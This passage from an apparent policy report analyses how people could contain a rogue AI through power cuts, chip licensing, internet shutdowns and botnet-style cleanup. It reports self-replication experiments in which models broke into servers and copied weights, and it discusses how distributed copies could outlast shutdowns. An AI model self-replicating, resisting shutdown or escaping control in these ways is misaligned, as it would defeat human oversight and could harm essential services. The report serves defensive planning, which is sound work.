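The simplest way to check that the power is off is to send someone to look. A utility can tell from outside whether a data center is drawing grid power, but not whether a generator is feeding a few racks, and an intruder could falsify readings from networked meters. An electrician with a handheld meter can check each supply cable, although checking a large campus might take a crew most of a day.

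Cutting the power leaves an AI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on the storage drives. Operators often set servers to start when electricity returns, and job-scheduling software may then resume whatever it was running. Before anyone restores power, workers need to lock the breakers open, disconnect the network cables and turn off automatic restart.

Gruetzemacher proposes requiring two people to restart large power systems after a shutdown, each proving their identity in person with more than one kind of credential. An AI that had taken over the control software could not then turn the power back on by itself, though it might still deceive or bribe the two people. Data centers would start in a dedicated safe mode so that staff could examine the machines before normal work resumed.

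In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an operating license for AI chips, Axios reports. A chip would stop working unless a regulator or manufacturer kept renewing its authorization. In principle, this could disable a chip that nobody could find.

The delay would depend on how long each license lasted. With 30-day licenses, a chip that had renewed the day before could run for another 29 days. Shorter licenses would stop an AI sooner, but every licensed chip would need more frequent contact with the issuer. If the chips renewed over the internet, a network shutdown would eventually stop them all, including any that hospitals were using.

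Versions of this technology exist, but they would need hardening against skilled attackers, and countries with advanced chips would have to agree to require it. Barnett and colleagues are less positive about the technology. They rated usage controls built into chips Low, meaning they knew of no working prototype in 2025. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about one design, which puts a secure processor beside the AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could develop and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Someone would then have to install it on millions of chips. Until that happened, licenses would do little about the chips already in use.

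### From one building to a whole grid

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure people have to disrupt. The last column shows what each class would probably mean for manual fallbacks.

| Class | What people shut off | Effect on essential services |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI's jobs, or at most one data center | Most are unaffected |
| 1 | Groups of data centers, cloud regions or networks | Many lose outside connections and cloud services, as in isolated mode |
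| 2 | Critical infrastructure, including power and production | Blackout mode |

For a hostile AI, officials would move up the classes as needed and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Higher classes would need approval from more senior officials. For accidents, such as chain reactions among AI systems, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers that trip quickly and are easy to reset. These should disconnect if they fail, as OpenAI's Control Room does.

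The steps between classes may be large. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI that has spread beyond one data center is unlikely to occupy only two or three, because by then it would probably have many coordinating copies. If officials had practiced switching off a single building, their next realistic option might be switching off a whole cloud region.

Cutting power to a shared data center would harm organizations with no connection to the AI. Data centers often serve many customers, and hospitals and utilities increasingly rent computing instead of owning it. A hospital might lose access to patient records or appointment systems, and a water utility might lose access to its maintenance records and the software that sends out crews. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites in several countries for much of a day,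 and a deliberate shutdown could last far longer.

Sites that hold only AI chips are better targets for a power cut, because fewer essential services depend on them. Officials would still need to know which customers were using the chips. Hospitals and utilities can reduce the harm by keeping local copies of the records and software they need most.

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the AI's damage roughly equals the damage the measures would do. That rule is hard to apply to an AI that has done little so far and may be about to do much more. Officials who wait for that threshold could lose the chance to act while the AI is still in one building.

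Class 2 should be a last resort. Gruetzemacher expects it to affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water, and wants very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level before it is used. Strong evidence may take time to gather, so crews will probably have been running services by hand for some time before the power is cut.

### Trading isolated mode for blackout mode

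The main problem with a regional power cut is that it also cuts electricity to the fallbacks. Suppose a town has electric pumps with trustworthy manual controls, enough treatment chemicals for 30 days, and two days of water in its tower. If the authorities cut the region's power on the fifth day of manual operation, the time left to end the emergency before the town runs out of treated water falls from 25 days to two, unless the town has generators.

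The AI's data centers may keep running on backup power for as long as the town can cope without the grid. Their 48 hours of diesel would last as long as the town's two days of stored water, and many phone masts would fail long before either ran out. Hospitals would compete with the data centers for fuel deliveries. Unless crews also shut down the data centers' generators, people could suffer the worst effects of the blackout while the AI kept running.

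But if crews can reach those generators, they know where the data centers are and can usually cut them off individually, so a regional blackout adds little. A blackout is more useful against machines that nobody has located, especially ordinary computers in homes and offices, most of which have no backup power beyond a laptop battery. The case for accepting a blackout therefore depends on whether a dangerous AI can run on such machines.

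Where possible, a utility should disconnect the data centers and leave the waterworks and hospitals connected. This is easiest for large data centers because they often have their own substations. Smaller ones may share a power line with hundreds of other customers, so someone would have to open the switches at each data center.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, for pumps, fans and controls. To restore power after a complete blackout, a process called a black start, engineers begin with a few plants that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric dams or small gas turbines. They use these to power a line to a larger station, start it, and reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand does not exceed supply. Once several areas are running separately, engineers match their frequencies and join them together.

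After the blackout of April 28, 2025, grid operators took about 16 hours to re-energize Spain's transmission grid and about 12 hours to re-energize Portugal's. Spain had help from the French and Moroccan grids. After the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, most customers had power again within two days, but parts of the United States waited four days.

A planned shutdown has some advantages over these accidents. Operators could leave certain power stations running at low output to supply themselves, and place crews at important substations beforehand. But neighboring grids might also be off, and engineers might not trust their control software. They would also have to work quickly because substation batteries last only hours, and crews would need radios or phones to coordinate each step.

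A fallback has to last through both the deliberate blackout and the restart that follows. If the restart takes 16 hours, a town with two days of water can endure about 32 hours of blackout before engineers have to begin restoring power. If the restart takes two days, they have to begin immediately. In both cases, a data center with 48 hours of diesel could still be running at that point.

Gruetzemacher notes that officials could cut power first, then disable the networks before restoring power. This could shorten the blackout. During the outage, crews could lock known data centers out of the grid. When electricity returned, essential services would be back in isolated mode. The AI's surviving machines might also have power, so containment would depend on keeping the networks off.

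## Shutting down the internet, and other global measures

Cutting an AI's network connections is meant to stop it from copying itself to new machines, coordinating its existing copies, and remotely accessing pumps, breakers and other infrastructure. The cut doesn't remove existing copies, so a copy in a data center with power can keep computing and can reconnect with the others when the network returns.

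In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organization, examines how the United States might cut off the whole internet. Vermeer considers only an extreme emergency in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. The measures in the paper could have a global effect, and the US might be able to carry them out alone at short notice.

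Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centers, though he thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy. His pessimism about global measures therefore doesn't apply to switching off a data center that people have already found.

### Withdrawing routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and its neighbors pass the announcement on. If a network withdraws its announcements, traffic from other networks can no longer reach it. As an example, Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* cites Facebook, which disappeared from the internet for about six hours in October 2021 after a BGP error.

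The largest backbone companies, known as Tier 1 networks, would have to withdraw their routes at almost the same time to make nearly the whole internet unreachable. There is no official list, but unofficial counts are usually between 10 and 20. Vermeer thinks most are headquartered outside the United States, so the US government could not order them all to act. If it controlled only the American ones, it might be able to isolate the US from the rest of the world.

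Even a coordinated withdrawal would probably be incomplete. Monitoring systems would detect such a large change, and some networks might automatically reject it or return to their earlier routes. Smaller networks also often link directly to one another without going through a Tier 1 company. A capable AI might use machines it already controlled to set up new routes over those links.

A government could also try to exploit BGPSec, an add-on that lets networks check cryptographic signatures on route announcements. Its certificates depend on five regional registries, so whoever controlled the registries could invalidate routes without approaching every backbone company. But few networks use BGPSec. In a 2022 survey of network operators in a routing security program, only 15 percent had reviewed or tested an early version.

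### Disabling name lookup

The domain name system (DNS) converts memorable names, such as website addresses, into the numerical addresses that computers use. At the top of the system are 13 root servers, which 12 organizations run from nearly 2,000 installations around the world. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Because all four countries are allies, Vermeer thinks targeting DNS may be the more feasible way to disrupt the internet.

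The effect would be slow because other servers keep copies of recent answers, and many network administrators keep a copy of the root servers' file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. It could take longer, because servers can usually keep records for top-level domains such as .com for two days.

Losing DNS might also do little to the AI, because a program can store numerical addresses instead of looking up names. "DNS is a solution to a human problem," Vermeer writes. This may be the easiest of the three methods to carry out but also the least useful, since most people would lose the web and email while copies of the AI continued to exchange messages.

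### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Internet exchange points are places where networks connect to exchange traffic. More than 1,000 of them have at least two connected networks, and the Internet Society, a nonprofit, counts more than 1,500 active ones. Companies operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Such cables carry over 99 percent of internet traffic between continents.

Physical disconnection is harder for an AI to undo than a software change, because the AI would need a robot or a human helper to plug a cable back in. But Vermeer estimates that disconnecting the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly unanimous international agreement. He judges that nobody could physically disconnect the entire internet fast enough to counter a rogue AI.

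A more realistic plan would target the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, in places such as Frankfurt, London, São Paulo and Northern Virginia, and important groups of cables. Vermeer thinks this would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites, connections within each country and private links between large companies would still work, and some of those companies have their own undersea cables.

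A partial cut to the internet is likely to slow an AI's copying of itself much more than the coordination between its copies, because copying requires sending far more data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which would take around 22 hours to send over a link of 100 megabits per second. A cut that left only slow or crowded links could therefore seriously hold back the spread of large models. But an instruction to an existing copy might be only a few kilobytes, which almost any link can carry in a moment.

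Vermeer concludes that all three methods would at best hinder or contain the AI. People would have to eradicate it by some other means, and organize that work without the internet.

### Electromagnetic pulse and AI against AI

Vermeer also considers electromagnetic pulse weapons but concludes that they may not be viable. Buildings shield the computers inside them to an unpredictable degree, damage to power grids could cripple the human response, and other nuclear powers might mistake the pulse for an attack on them. He finds AI tools relatively more promising, but highly speculative. One type would spread across machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and another would hunt down the rogue AI and delete it. The second type could run on whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But a tool independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might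 also escape human control. The AI researcher Nate Soares told Vox that he was even more skeptical of this idea.

Once an AI has spread worldwide, Vermeer told Vox, "We have only bad options left to us." The options are bad partly because the paper assumes one country acts alone and in a hurry. If governments and companies planned together beforehand, Vermeer writes, they could respond locally, regionally and nationally instead of relying on one global measure.

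### National shutdowns in Egypt and Iran

Nobody has ever shut down the global internet, but several governments have cut off their own countries. The table compares one shutdown in Egypt with two in Iran. Researchers used different methods to measure what stayed connected, so those figures are only roughly comparable.

| Shutdown | Time to take effect | What stayed reachable from abroad | Length | Estimated cost per day |
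|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | About 20 minutes for most address blocks | 6% of address blocks | Just over 5 days | $18 million |
| Iran, January 2026 | Just over 2 hours | About 3% of networks, in response to test traffic | About two and a half weeks | About $40 million |
| Iran, February–May 2026 | About a day to fall to 1% of normal connectivity | About 1% of the usual number of computers | 87 days | $30–40 million in direct losses |

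Egypt's government ordered an internet shutdown on January 27, 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The country's five main internet providers disconnected about three minutes apart, which suggests that someone may have phoned each in turn, according to Scientific American. The shutdown was relatively easy because there were only a few providers, and most of the undersea cables led to one exchange that the state telephone company controlled.

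*Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, by Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, reports that one Egyptian provider stayed online for several days after the others had gone offline. Its customers included the stock exchange and the National Bank of Egypt, which may be why the government spared it at first. Officials ordering a shutdown against an AI would face similar pressure to exempt banks and hospitals, and the AI could try to use any connection they left open.

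The behavior of malicious software on Egyptian computers hints at how a cut might affect an AI. Withdrawing a route stops traffic from coming in but doesn't always stop it from going out, so computers apparently infected with Conficker, a worm that searches for new victims without instructions, continued to send traffic abroad. Other infected machines belonged to a botnet and seem to have lost contact with their controller. They remained infected, and after the routes returned, they joined a scan that the botnet was running worldwide.

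Iran's shutdowns relied on a state company's central gateway, which carries most of the country's international traffic. In January 2026, also during protests, the company left most of its routes in place but blocked the traffic at the gateway, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). The company did much the same from February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

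This made the shutdowns hard to observe. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80 to 88 percent of Iran's address blocks were still announced to the world while almost no traffic was getting through. After each restoration, scans seemed to find 3.6 times as many computers as before, but most of the replies were false and came from equipment at the gateway. Officials checking whether a cut had isolated an AI would therefore need several kinds of measurement.

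Some of the connections that survived were left open deliberately. The networks still reachable through the gateway included the core of the mobile phone system and the state's own backbone. Other connections only appeared to survive the block. They belonged to services that looked Iranian but sent their traffic through other countries, so the block never applied to them.

Other people bypassed the gateway. Activists had smuggled in about 50,000 terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service, since 2022. Aceto and colleagues report that jamming in January destroyed up to 80 percent of data packets in some areas but had little or no effect in others. In the first days of the shutdown, people also downloaded more than 72,000 copies of an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. None of these channels could replace a national network, but they might be enough for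 an AI that needed only to pass short instructions.

Iran had also used a shutdown as a cyber defense. During its war with Israel in June 2025, it cut its international internet traffic by about 90 percent, and the government said it did so to deter Israeli cyberattacks. Millions of Iranians still kept some access to the outside world.

Both of those countries were easy to disconnect. Countries such as the United States and Germany would be harder, because they have many independent providers and cross-border links, and no single gateway where a government could block them all.

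### What a long cut costs

The spring shutdown in Iran lasted almost as long as Australia's three-month isolation target, but it was a much easier test because Iran has a domestic network that can work without the global internet. That network kept running throughout the war, according to AFP's *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026), so hospitals, banks and government offices could still reach one another. An AI with several copies inside the country could have used the same network to coordinate them.

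The January shutdown was harsher at first because the authorities also cut the domestic network and landlines, leaving people with only limited and intermittent phone calls. But the worst of it was brief, so we can't tell from it how essential services would manage after months without any network.

The cost estimates are rough. Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reports that the services Egypt blocked made up about 3 to 4 percent of its economic output. Factnameh's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) similarly multiplies Iran's daily output of about $1 billion by the 4 percent it attributes to the digital economy. According to RFE/RL, an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect damage at $70 million to $80 million. Over 87 days, direct losses alone would total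 $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion.

The world economy produces roughly $115 trillion a year, so if a global cut also cost 4 percent of output, the world would lose about $13 billion a day. The true figure would probably be much higher, because a global cut would disrupt payments, shipping and manufacturing everywhere at once, whereas Egypt and Iran could still buy goods from countries with working networks.

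The cost of an internet shutdown does not necessarily make a government end it quickly. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that the number of indefinite shutdowns is rising each year. When Iran began to reconnect on May 26, traffic that day reached only 40 percent of its highest level so far in 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic. More than a week later, access was still very slow and many platforms remained restricted (ACLED, *Has Iran really restored internet access?*, 2026). A state with a central gateway can evidently keep its network cut for months, so the length of a shutdown may be limited more by how long its people and essential services can cope.

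### Cutting the core or cutting each boundary

All the measures so far are core cuts, which disable parts of the internet that everyone shares. In a boundary cut, the operators of each essential service put it into isolated mode. The CI Fortify program asks operators to prepare for this.

A prepared water utility can make a boundary cut within minutes, without the agreement of a backbone company or a foreign government. By contrast, Gruetzemacher expects that dealing with an AI entrenched in several countries would require international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. Boundary cuts also leave the public internet running, so responders can still communicate and shops can take card payments.

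Utilities can practice boundary cuts one at a time, but nobody can rehearse shutting down the global internet. Reconnecting after a boundary cut is also easier to manage, because one utility can go back online and watch for trouble before others follow.

A boundary cut protects only the services that make it, and services depend on one another. An attack on the power company can still push an isolated waterworks into blackout mode. If a town needs its power, water and sewage utilities all to disconnect, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all three succeed is only about 34 percent. A boundary cut also does nothing about an intruder who is already inside.

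Isolating a utility does not stop the AI, which can keep copying itself across the public internet and attacking anyone still connected. The utility may have to stay isolated until someone else deals with the threat, without knowing how long that will take.

The two kinds of cut can work together. A core cut would put every service into isolated mode at once, including those that had never tried it. If the essential services had already disconnected themselves in an orderly way, officials could cut the core with less risk of stopping the water or the power. They could also take longer to decide whether a core cut was necessary, though the AI might use that time to spread.

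## Whether a distributed AI would survive

Cutting power to known data centers or shutting down parts of the internet would not remove copies of an AI running on other people's machines. The number and capability of these copies would depend on the hardware each one needs.

### What a copy needs in order to run

A copy of the AI needs storage for its weights and enough fast memory to use them. A copy spread across several machines also needs fast links between them.

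Storing copies of itself would be the easy part for a distributed AI. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, have roughly a trillion parameters. One example is Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

Running the model quickly is harder. Kimi K2 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer has to read about 32 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300, a data-center chip, can read that much from its own memory in about 2 milliseconds. A home computer reading the parameters from a fast solid-state drive would take about 3 seconds.

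The table gives examples of hardware that could hold each size of model in fast memory, at half a byte per parameter. Running the model also takes some extra memory.

| Parameters | Space for the weights | Hardware with enough fast memory |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | About 5 GB | Some phones and small home devices |
| 27 billion | About 14 GB | One high-end gaming card (32 GB) |
| 122 billion | About 61 GB | One H100 data-center chip (80 GB) |
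| 1 trillion | About 500 GB | Two B300 data-center chips (576 GB) |

An AI could also split a large model across many home computers, each holding a few of its layers. If each computer had 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, a trillion-parameter model would need at least 63 of them. Every token would have to pass through all 63 in turn, which would take about 1.9 seconds with a delay of 30 milliseconds per step. An AI agent might write 100,000 tokens in a long task, which would take more than two days at that speed. A data center producing 100 tokens a second would finish in 17 minutes.

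The 63 computers could work on several tasks at once, which would raise their total output but not speed up any one task. The AI would also need spares, because if each computer were online 99 percent of the time, all 63 would be online together only 53 percent of the time. Gruetzemacher likewise expects excessive delays for an AI running across consumer devices.

An AI that wanted to survive outside data centers would therefore do better to run many complete copies of a small model than one large model split across machines. The main question is how much a small model can do.

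### The argument for survival

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made an early version of the distributed-survival argument in 2024. Its rogue replication threat model treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar threat models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of them list self-replication as a core ability.

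The argument has four steps:

1. An AI copies itself onto machines that belong to many different owners.
2. Each copy can run, and make more copies, without help from the others.
3. Nobody has a list of all the machines or authority over them.
4. Any single cut therefore misses some copies, and these rebuild the population.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports the third step, concluding that once a self-sustaining population is loose, no party can enforce a shutdown across all the systems it runs on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls shutting down servers ineffective against an AI that can replicate reliably. That is too strong, because shutting down a server still stops the copies on it. The argument only shows that one round of shutdowns is unlikely to be enough.

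### What experiments have found

Early tests gave the AI a head start. Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to the computer it was to copy itself onto, and a 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 70 percent of attempts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test that divided replication into separate tasks. The best models were good at obtaining compute but struggled to set up copies on it and keep their access.

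In 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether an agent could break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Leaving out runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent.

Newer models did much better than older ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. The Claude models were copying the weights of the larger Qwen model because they had no access to their own.

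The copies could also copy themselves. Given a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy held its own weights and didn't depend on the machine it came from, so switching off the first machine would not have stopped the others.

However, the researchers had built the target servers with an easy weakness and no further defenses, and they told the agent where to find them. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

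A model's size is another obstacle to its spread. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. This is a good objection to large models spreading through companies, but it is weaker for a 5-gigabyte model moving between homes, where nobody is watching the network and a film download can be that big.

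Copies can also spread to machines too weak to run a model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe a worm they built that runs open-weight models on the computers it takes over and works out a new attack for each target. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the results of 15 week-long trials of the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself to about 20 of them on average.

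The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers did not try to make the worm stealthy. Dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, canceling stolen passwords and fixing the weaknesses would still block its spread. Machines with powerful chips could also run the computation for copies on weaker ones, so removing one powerful machine might disable several copies.

The most direct challenge to shutdown plans is *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Zhou and Freeman wrote for Anthropic in October 2026. They reported that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. They are concerned about cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

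Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. An AI that spread by replicating would have no central point to shut off, but it might spread slowly, taking days to double.

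### Whether rogue deployments withstand an investigation

Making copies is a different ability from keeping them running while people search for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the second ability inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or make one withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

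A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a misaligned model might start such a deployment. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) reports that the researcher expected a model trying to achieve anything meaningful to be caught within days, or weeks at most. The agents were weak at long, unsupervised projects. When METR gave one model $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, it earned nothing in any of four runs. An AI that had to rent its own servers would have struggled to pay for them.

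This is the best evidence against the survival argument, but it dates from February and March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The evidence also describes companies with logs, billing records and security staff, none of which a family with an infected TV box has.

In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, despite the Hugging Face incident, so there is no real case of a self-sustaining AI population from which to measure survival or growth.

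### How fast the survivors could regrow

Simple arithmetic shows what a single cut might achieve. Suppose a fraction *f* of the running copies survives, and the population then doubles every *d* days. It is back to its old size when *f* × 2^(*t*/*d*) = 1, which gives:

*t* = *d* × log₂(1/*f*)

If 1 percent of copies survive and the population doubles every seven days, it regains its old size in about 46 days. If only 0.1 percent survive, it takes about 70 days. Both inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real AI, though a seven-day doubling time is in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that doubling takes days.

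| Copies that survive | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 days | 23 days | 100 days |
| 1% | 20 days | 46 days | 199 days |
| 0.1% | 30 days | 70 days | 299 days |

If the AI's population doubles weekly, leaving a tenth as many copies running after the initial cut delays its recovery by only about 23 days. Halving its growth rate doubles the recovery time, so fixing the weaknesses that let it spread may help more than removing a few more copies on the first day.

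Copies that survived a power or network cut could start spreading again only when it ended, unless they still had working connections. In Air and colleagues' experiment, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If the population doubled every hour, one copy would become more than 16 million in a day. But growth would slow as vulnerable machines became scarce, and the AI would run out of suitable machines long before it reached that number.

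### When removals outpace growth

For the population to keep shrinking, people have to remove copies faster than the AI adds them. If it would double every *d* days when left alone, the share they must remove each day is more than:

1 − 2^(−1/*d*)

This is about 9.4 percent a day for a population that doubles every seven days, about 21 percent if it doubles every three days, and 2.3 percent if it doubles every 30 days.

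Suppose responders remove 20 percent of the AI's copies each day from a population that would otherwise double weekly. A population of 10,000 would fall below one in about 74 days. If a single cut had first removed 99 percent of the copies, the cleanup would take about 37 days. Such a cut therefore helps a great deal if sustained cleanup follows.

That pace may be hard to reach. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If responders removed half the existing copies every 10 days, a population that would otherwise double every seven days would still double about every 23 days. Owners of home devices might take far longer to notice an intrusion.

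Small populations may also be less able to recover than the formula suggests. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population whose members work together to break into new machines. The chance that a joint attempt succeeds, *p*(*N*), rises with the number of members, *N*. A success adds κ new members for each existing one, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members in the time an attempt takes. It grows only if:

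κ × *p*(*N*) > μ

Without collaboration, the chance of success is the same at any population size, so size doesn't determine whether the population grows or shrinks. With collaboration, there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 members succeed 10 percent of the time and need 20 percent to break even. The critical size is about 463, so 10,000 such copies would recover if cut to 1,000. If cut to 100, they would die out without further action, as long as the usual losses continued.

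This would help anyone planning a shutdown, but the threshold is very uncertain. Doubling the benefit of collaboration in the example lowers the threshold from 463 to about 86, and more capable members lower it too. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy model, and the survivors of a real cut might keep using methods that the larger population had discovered.

### What botnet takedowns suggest

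Botnets are the closest real comparison, and police and technology companies have years of experience in fighting them.

Some botnets have survived the loss of most of their servers. In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified as critical to TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware. The criminals kept it running for more than a year afterward.

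Emotet's recovery was slower. It had infected more than 1.6 million computers in under a year before authorities from eight countries seized its servers in January 2021. That April, police used the captured servers to remove the software from infected machines. Emotet returned in November, ten months after the takedown, with help from TrickBot. By March 2022, researchers had counted about 130,000 newly infected computers. The two counts cover different periods, but Emotet was evidently still far below its old size after more than a year. A population that doubled weekly from 0.1 percent of its original size would have recovered in 70 days.

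The GameOver Zeus botnet is a closer parallel to a distributed AI, because its machines passed instructions to one another instead of relying on a central server. It included between 500,000 and a million infected computers in June 2014, when an international operation redirected them to a server that investigators controlled. Within six weeks, nearly all the active machines were contacting that server, but the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31 percent. Criminals soon released a new version of the malware.

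Defenders can take control of a botnet much faster than they can clean the infected machines, because those machines wait for orders. A self-contained AI copy could choose its own targets after losing contact with the other copies, so cutting its communications would do less to stop it.

Two other differences favor the defenders. Human criminals rebuilt TrickBot and Emotet from outside the infected machines, whereas a rogue AI without human helpers would have to rebuild from its surviving copies. An AI copy is also easier to notice than ordinary malicious software. A 27-billion-parameter model would take up almost half the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming graphics card, and the card could draw several hundred watts when busy. The owner might notice the noise, the heat or a slow computer.

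### Surviving without remaining dangerous

The Conficker worm, which kept searching for machines to infect during Egypt's internet shutdown, shows that a program can survive and still be of little use to its makers. Nearly a million machines still carried it six years after defenders began to fight it, but the defenders had blocked the internet addresses from which it was supposed to collect instructions.

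An AI that lost most of its compute would also lose speed and scale. If a cut reduced 10,000 copies to 100, work that all 10,000 could divide up and finish in a day would take the remaining 100 more than three months. The remaining copies would probably also be less capable, because the cut would be most effective against large models in data centers.

The loss of ability on any single task could be smaller. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, cutting a group from 10,000 members to 100 lowers a joint attack's chance of success from about 28 percent to 16 percent. Many targets also take little ability to attack. The attackers who disrupted Minnesota's water systems needed only poorly protected devices, and a few slow copies of a small model might manage a similar attack.

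The harm surviving copies could do therefore depends partly on the defenses they meet. Sourbut describes today's cybercrime as largely manageable, although it costs trillions of dollars a year. If the surviving copies were no more dangerous than ordinary criminals, utilities could switch from manual operation back to normal controls, with better security, before every copy had been found. If even a small number of copies could defeat well-protected controllers, utilities would have to keep working by hand much longer.

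### An AI that has just escaped and a widespread swarm

Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AIs by how capable they are and how deeply they have become entrenched in infrastructure:

| | Not yet entrenched | Widely entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | A nuisance: potentially harmful, but not hard to contain | A swarm: many simple copies on cloud servers, home computers and other devices |
| **More capable** | Just escaped: dangerous, but without backup copies or hardware | The worst case: a capable AI that has prepared for attempts to contain it |

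Gruetzemacher uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the period just after a capable AI escapes. During this window, the AI still depends on computers and networks that people can identify, so a fast, targeted shutdown could end the threat. A swarm of individually unsophisticated AIs is harder to eradicate because its members are widespread and keep making more copies. Removing it would take sustained effort, and cutting power to a few buildings would barely affect it.

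The more copies of an AI there are, the less likely a shutdown is to stop them all. Suppose one copy escapes, the number of copies doubles every week, and a shutdown has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. After four weeks there are 16 copies, and if the chances are independent, the shutdown stops all of them about 85 percent of the time. After ten weeks there are 1,024, and the chance of stopping them all is less than 1 in 10,000. In practice the chances would not be independent. For example, copies on servers rented from the same cloud company would tend to be stopped or missed together.

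The worst case is harder to reach than the swarm, because the most capable models need data-center chips. A frontier model would also have to steal its own weights first, and 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to them. Air and colleagues point out that a capable AI might avoid these obstacles by switching to another model or training a smaller one to imitate itself. Small models are also improving quickly. In the Palisade tests, a model that can run on a gaming card succeeded more often than both Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which were released in 2025.

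## Dormant copies and code placed in advance

The regrowth estimates assume that an AI's surviving copies are running and trying to spread. An AI might also have left behind dormant copies of itself or destructive code that activates later. Each undermines the buy-time argument in a different way.

| | Code planted in the controls | Dormant copy of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs in order to act | Only the controller that holds it | A computer able to run a model, and usually a network |
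| When it can do harm | During or after the shutdown, even in an isolated plant | After power and networks return |
| How people end the threat | Rebuild the controls at each plant | Find and delete the copies, or keep them cut off |

### Code that can act after the AI is gone

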